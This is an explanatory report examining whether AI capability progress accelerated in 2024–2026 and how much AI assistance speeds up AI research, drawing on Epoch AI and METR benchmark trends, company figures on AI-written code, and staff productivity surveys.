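Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the overall conclusion was the same for all four ways of preparing the data. Across those three measures, separate trends for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year on the ECI, while the best other models gain 6. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the time horizon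 would double about every four months for the best reasoning models and every ten months for the best others.

Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the study couldn't determine the growth rate. This matters for the dispute because a single change in training methods would produce one bend followed by a new straight line, while a feedback loop that keeps gaining strength would produce a curve that keeps bending, like the last few in the table. In April 2026 the data favoured the single bend, but not by enough to exclude the others. The reasoning split also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since by 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had succeeded and where to make the split.

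WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting it best and no sign of acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work. If so, that would support the reasoning-model explanation, because progress would have sped up only where companies applied the new training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could easily go undetected.

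### From seven months to four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and estimated that it was doubling every seven months. Models released since 2024 have improved faster, and their doubling time is now usually put at about four months, a figure that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) repeats from MIT Technology Review. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for doubling every seven months.

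The tasks themselves could have produced the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tests the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he finds that the assumption mostly holds, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

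The leading models seem to have crossed most of this easy range by the end of 2024, so some of the growth up to then came easily. That can't explain the later growth, which was on tasks well beyond that range. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every three and a half months or less. If anything, Fithian's correction makes the pace since 2025 more impressive compared with the earlier pace.

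The human timings are another possible weakness. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those timings included. METR's standard method ignores people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

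The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every horizon twice as long leaves the doubling time unchanged. Only an error that grows with the length of the task would change it. ErnestScribbler says METR may have introduced such an error by having stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but he couldn't test this.

### The ceiling that Mythos reached

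By early 2026 METR's test suite had few tasks hard enough to challenge the best models. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite in January, but people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the number literally, because the test was nearly saturated and could hardly distinguish between strong models.

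A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too capable for the suite to measure reliably. METR tested an early version in March, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A saturated test can hide an acceleration. If a model solves nearly every task in the suite, analysts have to guess the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and a model with a 30-hour horizon may look much like one with a 60-hour horizon. For about half a year, just when the question had become pressing, the most cited measure was therefore of little use for detecting a second break.

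On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, its new task suite includes some more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks in the suite that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

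That result is close to what the post-2024 trend implied. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, doubling every 3.6 months gives about 44 hours by the date of METR's update, while doubling every seven months gives between 10 and 11 hours. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile, so a working week is near the top of the range she expected.

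Claude Fable 5 set an ECI record of 162.5 in June, which still stood in early August. By late autumn, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

### Why the 2024 break came too early for AI assistance

The timing of the break makes it hard to attribute to AI doing research. A model released in autumn 2024 was developed over the preceding months, when the best tools researchers had were models of roughly GPT-4's ability. Those models could complete a few lines of code or explain an error message, but they couldn't run experiments on their own for hours, and AI still wrote little of the companies' code. Such help might have sped up some researchers slightly, but it could hardly have doubled the pace of the whole field.

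Reasoning models are a much better candidate explanation for the break. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, close to the break, and separating reasoning models from others divides the data best. Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" covers several changes here. Within the same few months, developers began to spend more on reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power while answering, and have them write out their reasoning. The study can't separate these changes, but people devised all of them, and none required AI to do the research.

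The 2024 break is therefore strong evidence that the pace rose. It also supports the claim that, at least at the start, the pace rose for reasons other than AI's contribution to research.

The argument from timing doesn't explain why the faster pace has lasted. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once spending on reinforcement learning could no longer rise so quickly. That had not happened by November 2026. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or developers may have found other improvements. AI may also have begun to supply some of the progress that first came from reinforcement learning. Capability scores can't show which explanation is right, because the trend would look the same in each case.

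### Is there a second break in 2026?

AI assistance would be a far more plausible cause of a break in 2026, when agents did much of the coding, than of one in 2024. Many people saw Mythos as the start of such a break. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and it represented about six months of progress on the company's internal index.

Todd reviewed the evidence that spring and considered four explanations:

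- **Chance or catching up.** One model is one data point, and Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, so it may simply have drawn level.
- **An unusually large training run.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A company can make such an increase once, but it can't repeat it every two months.
- **General agent skills.** A model that has learned to plan and to correct its mistakes over a task of several weeks may be able to do the same over several months. Time horizons would then grow faster and faster.
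- **Faster researchers.** AI might have made Anthropic's staff so productive that progress had roughly tripled.

He thought the first two were the most plausible but didn't rule out the others. He doubted the last because he estimated that AI had increased the overall pace only about 1.2-fold, far too little to explain the jump. In a comment, one reader disputed the idea about general skills, pointing out that a junior developer who can deliver a feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and lead a project that takes years.

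Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the public ECI scale, roughly on the industry's trend. This is consistent with a large jump at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had scored 155.0 at release, and the best model by March, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6, so Mythos was an estimated six points above Opus 4.6 but only two or three above the best existing model. The public-scale estimate isn't independent of Anthropic's own scores, however, because it was converted from them.

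Todd suggested watching whether Mythos would reach a time horizon of six hours at 80% success, as Anthropic's scores implied it would. By his later count, the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April, which suggests that Mythos fell well short.

The other question was whether the next big releases would score above the ECI trend. A line through GPT-5 that rises 14 points a year gives 159.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, and 161.7 for Claude Fable 5, released in June. Epoch AI's published scores are 161.7 and 162.5. The models are therefore 1.8 and 0.8 points above the line, much less than the uncertainty in either score.

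By the same scores, progress was about as fast after GPT-5 as before it. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5. Shorter periods can suggest either an acceleration or a stall. The rate was about 20 points a year between November 2025 and April 2026, but the record rose by less than one point in total between late April and early August.

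The case for a second break is stronger for Anthropic alone. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running forum thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by developer and attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI. In this breakdown, Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. The published scores roughly agree. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5.

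nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic got it a year later. The field hasn't doubled its pace twice, as one might expect if AI assistance had added a second boost to the first. On this view people are crediting coding agents with a speed-up that looks just like an earlier one in which agents had no part.

The similarity is only suggestive. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation requires a delay of more than half a year between adopting the method and getting its full benefit. Timing also makes AI assistance very unlikely as the cause of OpenAI's break, but it is much weaker evidence against AI assistance as the cause of a break in late 2025, when agents were already useful. Both causes could have contributed.

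The time horizon doesn't settle the question either. A doubling time of 3.6 months is the same as the tenfold annual growth people had estimated at the beginning of the year. METR's new suite therefore gives no sign of a second break across the industry, or of the steadily shrinking doubling time that the idea about general agent skills would imply.

All of this evidence concerns released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that released models alone could suggest a single jump in capability at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out this reading.

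### Frequent releases and checkable tasks

Companies now release models much more often than they did in 2023, and this alone can look like faster progress. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead was o1's, at a little over three months.

If a developer improves its internal models by a steady 12 points a year and releases one model a year, the public's best model is on average 6 points behind the internal one. If it releases a model every three months, the average gap is only 1.5 points. Switching from yearly to quarterly releases therefore gives the public record a one-time boost averaging 4.5 points, even though internal progress has not sped up. Frequent releases also add more data points for recent years, so an analysis that counts every release equally gives those years more weight.

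Epoch AI addressed this by drawing a line between successive records and comparing the curves day by day instead of release by release, and the acceleration remained. A more frequent release schedule also can't explain two years of faster progress, because it gives only a one-time boost.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects easy to test and well suited to reinforcement learning, so developers have concentrated their training on the kind of work the measures cover. As the study notes, progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less or not at all.

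METR's tasks have a similar bias. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration, as METR (2026) noted in January. METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks grade it.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

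These are poor results for models that can finish a week of programming, and the tasks are closer to research than most benchmark tasks. But like the gap Naam found between extrapolated and internal time horizons, they concern the level of ability, not the pace of improvement. When METR measured time horizons in other fields, the levels differed widely but the trends were similarly exponential. No comparable series of results exists for judgment tasks like those in the November update, so it remains unknown whether progress on them has accelerated.

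## Company records of how much code AI writes

Company records are better evidence than benchmark scores of who does the work of building a model. Since late 2024, several developers have published figures for how much of their code AI writes, and these figures have risen sharply. But the companies count different things, and the amount of code written is a poor measure of research.

### Google's figures

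On 29 October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "more than a quarter of all new code at Google is generated by AI" and that engineers then review and accept it. Much of this code came from code completion, which proposes the next few words or lines while a programmer types. In April 2025 Pichai raised the figure to well over 30%, which he described as the share of submitted code in which people had accepted AI suggestions.

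The reported share of code written by AI depends heavily on what is counted. In June 2024, Google researchers reported that code completion supplied 50% of the characters in new code, twice the figure Pichai gave later. The two figures could both be correct, because the researchers counted only characters that a programmer had typed or accepted as a suggestion and excluded pasted code.

By autumn 2025, AI was generating 50% of Google's new code. On 22 April 2026 Pichai put the share at 75% and said engineers still had to approve the code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In October 2026 the share was over 75%. By then, "AI-generated" code included whole changes that an agent had written from an instruction, as well as completions of lines that a person had started.

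Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separates the two better by giving the share of code changes that agents produced with little human involvement. That share was 11.9%, up from 7.5% in April 2026. A code change is a set of edits that a programmer or an agent submits together for review. It can be one line or several thousand, so the 11.9% can't simply be subtracted from the 75%. Still, people steered or contributed to about 88% of changes at a company where AI wrote most of the code.

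The smaller figure, the agents' share of changes, is also the more informative one to follow. It grew by a factor of about 1.6 in roughly six months, while the headline share went from 75% to "over 75%". Someone who followed only the headline share could have concluded that automation at Google had stalled over the summer. If the agents' share kept growing by the same factor every six months, it would reach half of all changes in about spring 2028, though two data points are very little to extrapolate from.

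### Anthropic's figures

The change came later at Anthropic and was faster. Claude's share of the company's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Merged code is code that has been added to the shared codebase a company runs, so this count leaves out suggestions that nobody used.

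Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative. Its records miss some of Claude's lines, and the lines not credited to Claude include code generated automatically by other software as well as code written by people. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

That difference matters here because a lot of research code never gets merged, so a count of merged code misses it. A researcher may write a script to launch one experiment, plot the result and never open the file again. But the count does include some research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes most AI research as a grinding search for small gains in efficiency, from adjustments to a model's architecture, its training data or the software that trains it. Much of that work is software engineering, and OpenAI gives researchers and engineers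 the same job title.

Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's merged code when the trend broke in 2024, which fits the earlier conclusion that the break came too soon for AI assistance to explain it. Claude's share was growing rapidly when Anthropic's own pace seemed to rise in late 2025, but this doesn't show that AI assistance caused the rise, because better models write more code regardless of what made them better.

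### A forecast and a slogan

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known forecast about AI-written code at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He expected AI to be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. He said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months, by March 2026, though programmers would still have to decide what to build.

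For the software industry, he was wrong by a wide margin. Sonar, a company that makes tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, so the share that AI wrote outright must have been lower. These are estimates from one survey, and EconoTimes notes that the share for the whole industry remains unmeasured, but there is no evidence that it was anywhere near 90%.

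In October 2025 Amodei said that his forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. Anthropic leaders' estimate does reach the 90% he forecast if scripts and experiments are included. Counting only merged lines, however, Anthropic still reported only "more than 80%" in May 2026, two months after the date by which he had expected AI to write essentially all code. On that stricter count his forecast was too early even for his own company, though someone who had ignored it in March 2025, when Claude's share had only just begun to climb, would have been further off.

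On 5 February 2026, OpenAI introduced a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI's staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. This is a literal example of the feedback loop, since a partly finished model helped people finish it.

OpenAI's statement, however, gives no figures for the model's share of the work or for how much longer the project would have taken without it. "Instrumental" could describe a tool that saved a week or one that saved half a year. Hyperdimensional reports that staff at the leading companies were by then often saying that models wrote most or all of their code. The same essay finds the models unreliable at running experiments over several days and weaker still at coming up with interesting hypotheses. One would expect such models to take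 over debugging and diagnosis before other parts of research.

### Eight times as much code

The volume of code is a more useful measure than the share written by AI, because the share cannot rise above 100%. Lines merged per Anthropic engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code itself and engineers no longer had to copy its suggestions into their files. They rose faster in 2026, as models worked on their own for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

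Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one obvious way the figure could be inflated.

The figure is also an average, so it may not describe a "typical" engineer. Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher whose estimate of researcher uplift starts from this figure, notes that it is total code divided by the number of contributors. A contributor is anyone who has written code in the previous twelve months. A few people who each run dozens of agents could therefore raise the average a great deal while the median engineer's output rose much less.

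The share and the volume can be roughly checked against each other. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of an engineer's eight units of code, the other 20% would be 1.6 units, or 60% more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. It's hard to believe that people now type more code than they did then, and one Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. At a share of 95%, the remainder would be 0.4 units, which is much more plausible. Either Claude's true share is well above 80%, as the leaders' estimate suggests, or other software writes much of the remainder.

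### From code to researcher uplift

To get from eight times as much code to an uplift, Kwa uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes, pessimistically, that AI doesn't help with anything else. If the amount of code grows eightfold and other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

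The assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and he is quite uncertain about it. The uplift is sensitive to this share. It is 4 if coding took two thirds of their time, exactly 2 at one third, and about 1.7 at one quarter. An uplift above 2 therefore requires that coding took up more than a third of the job, even if there are no doubts about the code itself.

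By contrast, the answer barely depends on how well code can substitute for other research work. This is surprising, because one would expect it to matter a lot. If every extra experiment script is useless until someone has thought about the last result, more code should hardly help. If a researcher can replace careful thought with brute-force trials, it should help enormously. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A low value means that the two kinds of work are needed together, and a high value means that one can largely stand in for the other. Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code are:

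| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The volume of code is the speed of coding multiplied by the hours researchers choose to spend on it. In the first row, extra code is of little use on its own, so researchers move most of their coding time to other work. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the former hours, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, which frees valuable hours for that other work. In the last row, code can replace nearly everything else, so researchers do almost nothing but code. Their coding hours nearly double, so a speed-up of only 4.2 is enough to explain the eightfold volume. The uplift is about the same in both cases because the speed-up is larger where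 extra code is less useful.

Part of this is luck. For values of σ near 1, the change in uplift is approximately

change in ln(uplift) ≈ β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1)

where M is the growth in code. The term in square brackets is zero when M is about 7.4, and at 8 it is only 0.08. With growth of fourfold instead of eightfold, the uplift would vary by about 7% either way as σ goes from 0.5 to 2, compared with 3% at eightfold. That is still a narrow range.

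The model also rules out the extreme case in which code and other work are needed in fixed proportions. In that case, even if coding became instantaneous, a researcher could at most double the time spent on other work, and so would have use for only twice as much code. Eightfold growth means that either the extra code was useful beyond that point or people were merging code they had little use for.

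AI probably speeds up some kinds of coding more than others. In a variant of the model, high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences, gets a much smaller speed-up than low-stakes code. If coding time was split evenly between the two before AI, low-stakes code becomes about 23 times as fast to write and high-stakes code almost three times as fast. The uplift then falls to about 2.5, or to between 2.3 and 2.7 for other splits that Kwa considers plausible.

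### Verbose code, marginal code and wasted time

All of these results depend on the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is equal to a line in 2024. Kwa gives three reasons why it may not be, and each lowers the estimate.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers added an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The range is wide because it rests on ten developers. The models were also much older. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold, and the variant with high-stakes and low-stakes code then gives an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

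Kwa doubts that verbosity accounts for more than a factor of about two. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. For verbosity to explain that later growth, the newer models would have to be far wordier than the ones just before them, and by anecdotal accounts they aren't. But he concedes that code may become bloated simply because people no longer have time to read it.

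The extra code may also do things that hardly matter. At METR, people have had AI build a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Nobody would have written this code by hand. It can still be a sensible use of time, since a script that takes a twentieth of the usual effort is worth writing even if it has little more than a twentieth of the usual value, but it shouldn't count as a full unit of code. In the model, each additional line is already worth less than the one before, so the correction applies only where the value drops faster than that.

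The last problem is that researchers may divide their time badly. The table is valid only if they spend their time where it helps research most, because the model's value for code is based on that choice. Kwa suspects that people also write code with AI because it is fun. In a hypothetical example, AI makes coding five times as fast, and a researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week now codes for 32. Code output rises eightfold, as at Anthropic, but other work falls from 20 hours to 8, and with β at one half the uplift is about 1.8. If the researcher had kept to the old hours, code output would have risen only fivefold, but the uplift would have been higher, at about 2.2.

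Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that about half of it might have very little value. Because these corrections multiply, the real growth in code would be closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold, and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush still found an uplift of 2 plausible, but he thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single metric.

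The basic estimate could also be too low, because AI helps with more than code. If it made the rest of the job 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Anthropic's researchers report a larger gain than that when asked. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. That seems fair if coding did take up half the job. But modest changes to two or three inputs bring the result below 2, and publicly available figures don't rule those changes out. Getting the uplift down to 1 is much harder, because nearly all of the additional code would have to be worthless.

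### What the code was worth

Beyond the line counts, there is good evidence that engineers' work has changed and that Claude does more than finish lines people have started. Anthropic describes engineers directing Claude and reviewing its code where they used to type their own. Human review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it, and a Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they can be merged. Anthropic tried this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website.

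There are far fewer records of how valuable that work is. Anthropic tracks whether Claude Code sessions succeed. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. The dependency viewer at METR would count as a success by that standard. The success rate measures how well Claude carries out requests, whether or not they were worth making.

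One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to value the extra work. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them among the work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and a company doesn't save four years of an engineer's time if it would never have spent them. The gain is whatever fewer errors are worth to Anthropic, and it's unknown how much of that helps make the next model better.

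The same gap also appears outside the AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. It is very unlikely that the world's programmers became 14 times as useful in that time.

*When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records that some observers see AI's role in research as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, are a precedent for the second view. They have written nearly all machine code for decades and made programmers far more productive, while people continued to decide what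 the programs were for.

Google and Anthropic could narrow the range with data that outsiders lack. Records of how researchers now divide their week would show which row of Kwa's table is most accurate, and comparing old and new code that does the same job would settle most of the argument about verbosity. In the October report that counts the agents' changes, Google also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and development.

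## What researchers report about their own speed

Asking researchers is a more direct way to estimate their uplift from AI. They know which parts of the job AI has made easier, and they can leave out unneeded code that a line count would include. At Anthropic, researchers' estimates rose from a gain of about 50% in August 2025 to about twelvefold by November 2026. But to make these estimates, researchers have to guess how much work they would have done without AI.

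### Anthropic's staff surveys

The August 2025 figure below comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* and the November 2026 figure from Cotra. Anthropic published the other two with or after its model releases.

| Date | AI in use | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude | 132 engineers and researchers | About 1.5 |
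| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff | Median 2, mean about 2.5 |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median about 4 |
| November 2026 | Internal models | Unknown number of staff | About 12 |

In February, answers ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain (uplifts of 1.3 and 8). Anthropic reports a median gain of 100% and a mean of 152% (uplifts of 2 and about 2.5). There were so few answers that the highest one alone raised the mean uplift from about 2.2 to about 2.5.

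Anthropic worded its March question more carefully, asking staff how much output they produced with Mythos compared with having no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds the answers plausible but expects the true uplift was "somewhat lower", partly because many people may not have thought hard about what the question meant.

Anthropic had another reason to be cautious. In the first weeks of using Mythos, staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. In some cases Mythos had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company checked only positive claims, so it wouldn't have noticed contributions that staff had overlooked. Still, people close to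 the work gave the model too much credit for events from the past few weeks.

Much less is known about the twelvefold figure. Cotra calls it an informal self-report and does not give the question asked or the sample. She finds it surprisingly close to her own estimate of about 10, but she also considers substantially higher or lower values plausible, so a self-report of 6 or 20 might also have seemed to fit. Better evidence may exist inside the company. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reviewed employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees for its assessment of Anthropic, but that the key evidence in the assessment is mostly redacted.

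### Could a model replace a junior researcher?

Anthropic also asked staff in February whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Of the 16 respondents, eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Yet the summary in the same document says none of the 16 believed the model could do this. Anthropic later said the numbers had gone down after a "clarifying dialogue" with respondents.

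Anthropic asked 18 people about Mythos. One thought the model was already a replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one within three months. The company suspected that these numbers would also have fallen after a follow-up conversation, but it didn't hold one this time.

The answers people gave before anyone discussed them barely changed, from five of 16 in February to five of 18 for Mythos. This is a fairer comparison than Todd's, which sets the five for Mythos against the zero for Opus 4.6 and makes the change over two months look large. Over the same period, the reported uplift doubled.

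Anthropic's February risk report relied on that month's survey to argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In May 2026, METR argued that the survey was little evidence of this, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample size alone is a serious problem, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to about one in six of all staff could have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level.

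METR's other objection, which matters more for the dispute about acceleration, was that AI could speed up research a great deal before it can replace any researcher, and a question about full replacement would miss this. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and other sources of evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

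### What an uplift of 4 would mean

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks the March figure is far too high. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April 2026, he estimates that Mythos gave an uplift of about 1.55 (usually rounded to 1.6), and about 1.75 for research engineering alone.

He gets there by asking for a stricter quantity. Suppose Anthropic could make all its technical staff work faster at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing, on condition that they gave up AI. The uplift is the speed at which the company would be indifferent between this and the present situation. Greenblatt distinguishes it from several other things people might mean by "four times as productive":

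- Anthropic would need four times as many people, without AI, to get as much done. This is a much weaker claim, as in Cotra's comparison with a team of ten.
- Last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker too, since people might not have bothered with some of those tasks.
- AI does three quarters of the work, however one counts it. This is hard to convert into an uplift at all.

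He puts the figure near 1.5 mainly because he believes that well-informed Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in some detail would do the same. He has also talked to employees and used the models himself. He calls his estimate low-confidence, and outsiders can't check it any better than they can check the poll. If he came to believe that the uplift was 4, his median forecast for AI that can fully automate coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

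Todd agrees with him and says the AI Futures team has a similar estimate. He also offers an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about an hour with 80% reliability, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research. He thinks abilities like these should let researchers automate less than half of their work. If AI takes over a fraction f of a job and needs no supervision, then

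uplift = 1 / (1 − f)

Under the formula, automating half of a researcher's job gives an uplift of 2. An uplift of 4 requires automating three quarters of it, and an uplift of 12 about 92%, so the larger figures make sense only if AI does most of the job. Todd's "less than half" is a judgment, and he allows that researchers could get more out of AI by switching to projects that need huge amounts of basic engineering.

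Dario Amodei also gave a modest estimate in a February 2026 podcast interview, putting the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He seems to have meant the company's overall progress, which also depends on computing power. Todd estimates that an uplift of 1.6 raises the overall pace by about 20%, so Amodei's figure fits Greenblatt's estimate better than it fits the answers from Amodei's own staff.

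### Speed, value and who answers

Honest answers can also be too high, because saving time on tasks isn't the same as producing more value. In a hypothetical example, a researcher used to spend a 160-hour month on her main project. With AI, the same work takes 80 hours. While her experiments run, she spends the other 80 having AI build dashboards and side analyses that would have taken 400 hours by hand. The month's tasks would have taken 560 hours without AI, so she has worked 3.5 times as fast. But if an hour of the extra work, done by hand, is worth a tenth as much as an hour on her main project, her month's output is worth 200 hours of main-project work, which is 25% more than before.

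Extras of this kind are common. In Anthropic's August 2025 study, 27% of the work staff did with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. The March wording excludes such projects, but people can easily still count small extras within a project.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the value. Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed. METR measured value with three questions, such as how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. The median answers were between 1.4 and 2.

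METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress, but people found it harder to judge. Two of the three questions should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't. METR also examined the seven people who reported a gain of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. It reviewed public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought "more output" described this better than "more valuable output".

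Self-selection probably pushes the results up further. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if heavy users were also more likely to respond, the median would be too high. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew of METR's 2025 trial, in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They may also have overcorrected for that finding, or their work may suit AI less well.

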